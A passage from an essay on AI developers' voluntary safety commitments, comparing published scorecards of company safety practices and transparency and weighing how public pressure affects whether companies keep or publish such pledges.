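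Many safety frameworks look more like Tesla's statements than like the smoke ball advertisement. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) found that most developers use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important steps like pausing development. It would be hard to prove that a company lied when it said only that it "may consider" a pause.

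Precise wording is easier to sue over. Law360's *2025's Defining AI Securities Litigation* (2026) discusses a case about self-driving vehicles in which claims based on technical terms survived an early challenge, while claims based on plain English versions of the same idea did not. The judge felt unable to assess the technical terms without expert help. Unfortunately, this could lead a developer's lawyers to prefer a vague assurance to a measurable threshold, which would tell the public more but might also expose the company to more lawsuits.

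### Scoring the companies

Researchers and campaigners have tried to replace scattered complaints with systematic scores. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divided the eight commitments of 2023 into 30 yes-or-no indicators and applied them to all 16 companies that had signed by 2024. Two of the researchers independently scored each company, using only what it had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on about three-quarters of the scores and settled the rest by discussion with their colleagues.

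Three other scorecards measure different things. Stelling and colleagues, at the nonprofit SaferAI, compared published safety frameworks with risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored how much companies disclose about their main models. The Future of Life Institute asked seven experts to grade safety practices more broadly.

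| Scorecard | What it covers | Criteria | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 16 companies' published evidence of keeping the White House commitments | 30 indicators | 13% (Apple) to 83% (OpenAI), average 53% |
| Stelling and colleagues | 12 safety frameworks | 65 weighted criteria | 8% (Cohere) to 34% (Anthropic), median 18% |
| Wan and colleagues | 13 companies' disclosures | 100 indicators | 14 (xAI and Midjourney) to 95 (IBM), average 41 |
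| Future of Life Institute | Nine companies' safety practices | 37 indicators | F (xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral) to C+ (Anthropic) |

Wang and colleagues gave Anthropic 80% for keeping its commitments to the White House, while Stelling and colleagues gave its framework 34%. The scores are compatible, because a company can keep most of its commitments and still have a framework that an aviation regulator would find seriously inadequate.

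The White House scores are a limited measure of whether companies kept their promises. A company scored zero if the researchers found no published evidence, though only one of the eight commitments required it to publish anything. The average for labelling AI-generated images and sound was high, at 92%, partly because companies that make neither received full marks. The lowest average was for protecting model weights, the files a thief would need to copy a model. It is given as 17% in the paper's abstract and 22.9% in its results. The difference seems to come entirely from Palantir, which has a zero in the text and full marks in the table.

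The scores also don't show whether the commitments changed what companies did. Companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, while those that signed in September averaged 45%. The researchers suspect that the early signers' business practices already fitted the commitments better. Every company reported its models' capabilities, but companies like to advertise those anyway. Isolating the effect of signing would require knowing how the companies behaved before they signed, or how similar companies that never signed behaved.

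The other scorecards also have limits. Stelling and colleagues scored what companies wrote, which may differ from what the companies do. The Future of Life Institute's experts could weigh the indicators within each subject as they liked, and the institute couldn't verify most of the companies' claims. The institute also gives companies credit for answering its survey, so a company that skips the survey because it dislikes the institute may lose marks for reasons that have little to do with safety.

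### Whether scoring changes what companies publish

The best evidence that public pressure works comes from the early history of the transparency index. In the first edition, in October 2023, companies averaged 37 out of 100. For the second, in May 2024, the researchers kept the same 100 indicators but asked companies to submit reports about themselves. Fourteen did, and the average rose to 58. Companies disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators, and some revealed for the first time how much computing power they had used in training.

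Companies put this information in reports they wrote for the index, so the index probably caused its release. Some of it was easy to give, as when companies clarified that they didn't use human labour to create training data. These disclosures don't show that the index changed how companies built their models.

After improving, the average score fell to 41 in 2025. New indicators and new companies may explain part of the fall, but some companies also disclosed less. AI21 Labs, one of the highest scorers, disclosed its training computation, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025. Wan and colleagues suggest that the biggest developers want to avoid an embarrassingly low score but have little reason to aim for a high one.

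Pressure has done even less to preserve the pledges to pause. The Future of Life Institute found in July 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned theirs, some of them citing competitors. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) described the voluntary system as eroding before governments had put a durable alternative in place. The institute had also graded the industry harshly the previous winter, as Kulp (2025) reported in *It's 'kind of jarring'*. Meta's overall grade then rose from D to D+, while xAI's fell from D to F and xAI stopped answering the institute's survey. Several companies did publish fuller frameworks over the same period, but legal deadlines in America and Europe were approaching, so the grades may have had little to do with their decision.

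A company that breaks a voluntary commitment still faces consequences. A reader's comment on the Center for AI Safety's newsletter mentions looking untrustworthy to regulators and employees, and possible claims for deceptive advertising. But four of the largest developers evidently decided that they could bear these consequences.

### Pressure without a judge

Public pressure is sometimes the only way to get a company to keep a promise. No court could have ordered Google to publish its model card in April 2025, and a state's attorney general can't fine a developer for breaking a pledge that falls outside the developer's legally required framework. If outsiders had to wait for a statute before demanding performance, companies could break such pledges without consequence.

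But a crowd can punish a company without hearing its side. Scorecards are better in this respect than boycotts. The transparency index sent companies their first scores and let them object, and Wang and colleagues published a reason for every score. A social media campaign has no set stage at which the company can respond. Mill's warning about the coercive power of opinion applies less to OpenAI, which can hire lawyers and publicists, than to a furniture mover in a small town or a junior employee named in a viral post.

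Influence is also very unequal. The Pentagon could offer or withdraw a large contract, while a person who has never bought an AI product has no business to withdraw, even though a catastrophe could harm her as much as anyone. Companies that sell mainly to businesses took the top three places in the 2025 transparency index, perhaps because business customers ask harder questions, although Wan and colleagues didn't test this. People who aren't customers can at least have some influence through a scorecard or a parliamentarian's letter.

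The most serious worry is that companies will publish less if critics use everything they publish against them. Bloomberg Law's *AI Hype Dials Down as Public Company Shareholder Suits Persist* (2026) reports lawyers' view that companies have grown more cautious about what they claim AI can do for them as the threat of lawsuits has risen. Investors may be better off without exaggerated claims about products, but similar caution about making safety commitments would do the public more harm.

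A strict commitment can also make a company less candid about its own models. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes one of Anthropic's arguments for dropping its pledge to pause. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had reached a dangerous level of capability could trigger very expensive safeguards or even a pause, so the company had a reason not to declare it. This is a fair criticism of letting a company judge when its own commitment applies, but an outside evaluator could make that judgement instead, without weakening the commitment.

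Pressure does more to discourage companies from publishing commitments if critics pursue only broken pledges. A company that never made a pledge then faces little criticism, and Anthropic will attract more anger for weakening its policy than Mistral does for having no full framework. The scorecards mostly avoid this problem. Wang and colleagues gave no credit for silence, and the Future of Life Institute gave Mistral its lowest score. Campaigners who want companies to keep publishing should likewise object at least as loudly to a missing framework as to a broken one.

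They should also distinguish a company that changes a commitment openly from one that quietly ignores it. Stelling and colleagues point out that outsiders can't easily tell a sensible revision from a retreat without a record of changes and the reasons for them. A company that explains a change in advance may still deserve criticism, as Anthropic did, but if it is treated the same as a company caught secretly breaking a commitment, it has little reason to explain itself next time.
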